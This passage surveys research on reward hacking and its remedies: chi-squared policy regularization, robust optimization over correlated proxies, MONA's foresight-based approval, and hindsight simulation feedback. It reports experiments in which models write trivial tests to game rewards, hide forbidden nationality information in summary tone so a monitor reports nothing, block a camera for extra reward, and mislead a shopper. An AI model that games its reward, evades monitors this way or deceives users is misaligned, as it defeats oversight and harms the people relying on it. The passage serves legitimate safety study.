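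How far can a system safely move from the base policy? The answer takes only a few lines. Measure the true reward $R$ and the proxy $P$ in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and an error $Z$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$P = rR + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

Let $\mu$ be the share of time that a policy spends on each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. The distance between the new policy and the base policy is the chi-squared divergence

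$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{base}})^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}}$$

A change of policy can't move the average of $Z$ by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Solving for the true reward therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[P] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. At a divergence of 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train systems to maximize the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The guarantee doesn't cover anything that the base policy never does.

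The KL penalty that developers already use for language models compares only the probabilities of individual actions, so it can miss two kinds of danger. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy emphasizes the price of insulin, a system that gives slightly less insulin each time acts much like the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The KL divergence also grows slowly when a system makes very rare events more common. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed error, it is only about 0.0003 nats, while the chi-squared divergence of the same model is about 100 million.

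Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
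| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The chatbot row compares only KL with chi-squared because the two ways of measuring distance cover the same thing when a chatbot gives a single response. The results in that row also use a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

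Without a penalty, every system ended up worse than the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty, the systems did better than the base policy in all five tasks. In the glucose task, they achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward brought, but in the pandemic task only 11%. A system that must stay close to a mediocre policy can't become much better than it. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer normally can't do.

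Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a system against the worst true reward that would still have a correlation of $r$ with the proxy. In the same units, that worst case is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[P]^2}$$

For the example with a divergence of 2, this gives a gain of 0.20 instead of 0.19. Both formulas reach zero at the same divergence, about 2.78, so the newer one doesn't prove any additional systems safe. But because it is the exact worst case, maximizing it can lead to a different system.

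Worst-case rewards were much better under the new method than under the older one. In standard deviations of the reward under the base policy, they were −268 versus about −51,000 in the traffic task, and −1.7 versus −255 in the glucose task. Liu and colleagues set the older method's penalty using the same assumed correlation as for their own method. They note that this explores only a narrow range of penalties, so the comparison may be unfair to the older method.

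The two methods were closer on true reward. With each method at its chosen setting, the new one did better in the pandemic task (−11.01 against −12.84) and slightly better in the glucose task, but worse in the other three. It protects against the worst case but gives up some reward when the worst case doesn't happen.

Liu and colleagues chose $r$ without using the true reward, which makes their procedure more realistic, but the results depend heavily on the value chosen. In their traffic runs, the base policy scored −1,004. The new method scored −750 with $r$ set to 0.3 and −733 with 0.4, but did worse than the base policy at the other seven values tested. They suggest estimating $r$ from a sample of cases with known true rewards, which the charity's random inspections would supply. If fifty inspections showed a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.26 to 0.68,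 a range that includes both good and bad settings for the traffic task.

### Foresight or hindsight?

Two other fixes for AI training change when someone judges an action. In one, an overseer judges it before the results are known, and in the other, users judge it after seeing some of the consequences.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose the first. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and every reward that follows, so at step $i$ the system maximizes

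$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount. With MONA, it maximizes only

$$r_i^{\text{now}} + r_i^{\text{approval}}$$

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what actually happened.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and another for passing them. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training (with no discount) adds the two rewards, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA counts only the first reward when it trains the model to write tests. That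 reward is 0.9 in both cases, so it doesn't favor trivial tests.

The models behaved as this predicts in ten training runs per method. Models given ordinary training earned more of the reward they were trained on, but their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training, so the experiment differs from normal practice.

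In a second experiment, a model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality, and models trained by either method were almost never penalized. But the ordinary models had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. One wrote favourably about a Welsh teacher with an income of 61,468 dollars and expenses of 61,113, and with concern about an otherwise identical English teacher. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, accuracy dropped sharply for the ordinary models but not for the MONA models.

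The penalty may not have taught the models to hide what they were doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary models still hid what they were doing. Farquhar and colleagues think the original model already tended to avoid the subject. The experiment still shows that a monitor can report almost nothing while the forbidden information decides the outcome.

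A third experiment used a small simulated world where an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The attempt ends when a camera detects a box falling in. An agent that plans far ahead can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, since the second point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task at all, and looking too far ahead led it to block the camera.

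The protection works only if approval does not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the trained model learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries. They warn that consulting a prediction market could fail in a similar way, because traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and persuade the overseer to approve.

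MONA also can't stop one-step tricks, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers, and it gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They propose MONA for much more capable systems whose plans people can't check, and don't recommend it for current ones.

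Flattery is another trick that takes one step, and the opposite repair may help. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), show evaluators a simulation of what happens after they follow an AI system's advice, and only then ask for feedback. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that a television has the feature they want. The customer might immediately rate this answer 0.9, and an honest "no" only 0.6. After a simulated purchase and an evening spent looking for the feature, the ratings might be 0.2 and 0.7, so training would favour the honest answer.

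Liang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in which an AI system gives advice, and in experiments with people. They report that it served users significantly better than training on immediate feedback, while satisfaction stayed high. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences develop over many stages.

Hindsight narrows the property gap between an answer that pleases people and one that serves them. But it creates a recording gap, because the simulated consequences may differ from the real ones, and it gives the system a reason to influence what the evaluator sees. The loan experiment with the fixed copy shows how that can go wrong. Simulation reduces this danger somewhat, because the system gains nothing by tampering with parts of the real world that the simulation leaves out.

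MONA removes the reason to tamper with later records or make later tests easier. But it creates its own property gap, because a plan can look good to the overseer without being good, and later results don't correct the overseer's mistakes. The charity would be doing something similar if it paid crews when an engineer approved their work and never looked at the complaints.

The choice between judging an event by its predicted effects and judging it by its observed effects depends on whether the judge's foresight or the later record is easier to corrupt. A customer asking an assistant about a television has poor foresight, and the assistant has little opportunity to interfere with what happens next, whereas an agent that writes its own tests has many opportunities to do so.

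| Repair | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, later-chosen or random measures | People aim at a known measure | Arguments and examples | Less fairness and slower learning; repeated results reveal secrets |
| Less weight on the score | Differences in gaming ability distort the score | A mathematical model | Unused information, and less reward for real improvement |
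| A cap | Extreme scores that come from errors or excessive effort | Examples and calculation | Outstanding cases look like good ones; pressure remains below the cap |
| Random inspection | The score misses the property | Calculation | Visits, mistaken penalties, and inspectors whom crews can mislead or bribe |
| Additional measures | Neglect of whatever the score omits | Examples and a simple model | More data to collect and more measures to guard |
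| Staying close to a base policy | The proxy fails in unfamiliar situations | A theorem and five simulated tasks | Smaller improvements; someone must choose the penalty or estimate $r$ |
| Approval by foresight (MONA) | Early actions that corrupt later scores | Three small experiments | Good plans that the overseer can't understand; one-step tricks remain |
| Feedback after simulated consequences (RLHS) | Answers that please at first and harm later | Three simulated tasks and experiments with people | Errors in the simulation, and a reason to manipulate what evaluators see |
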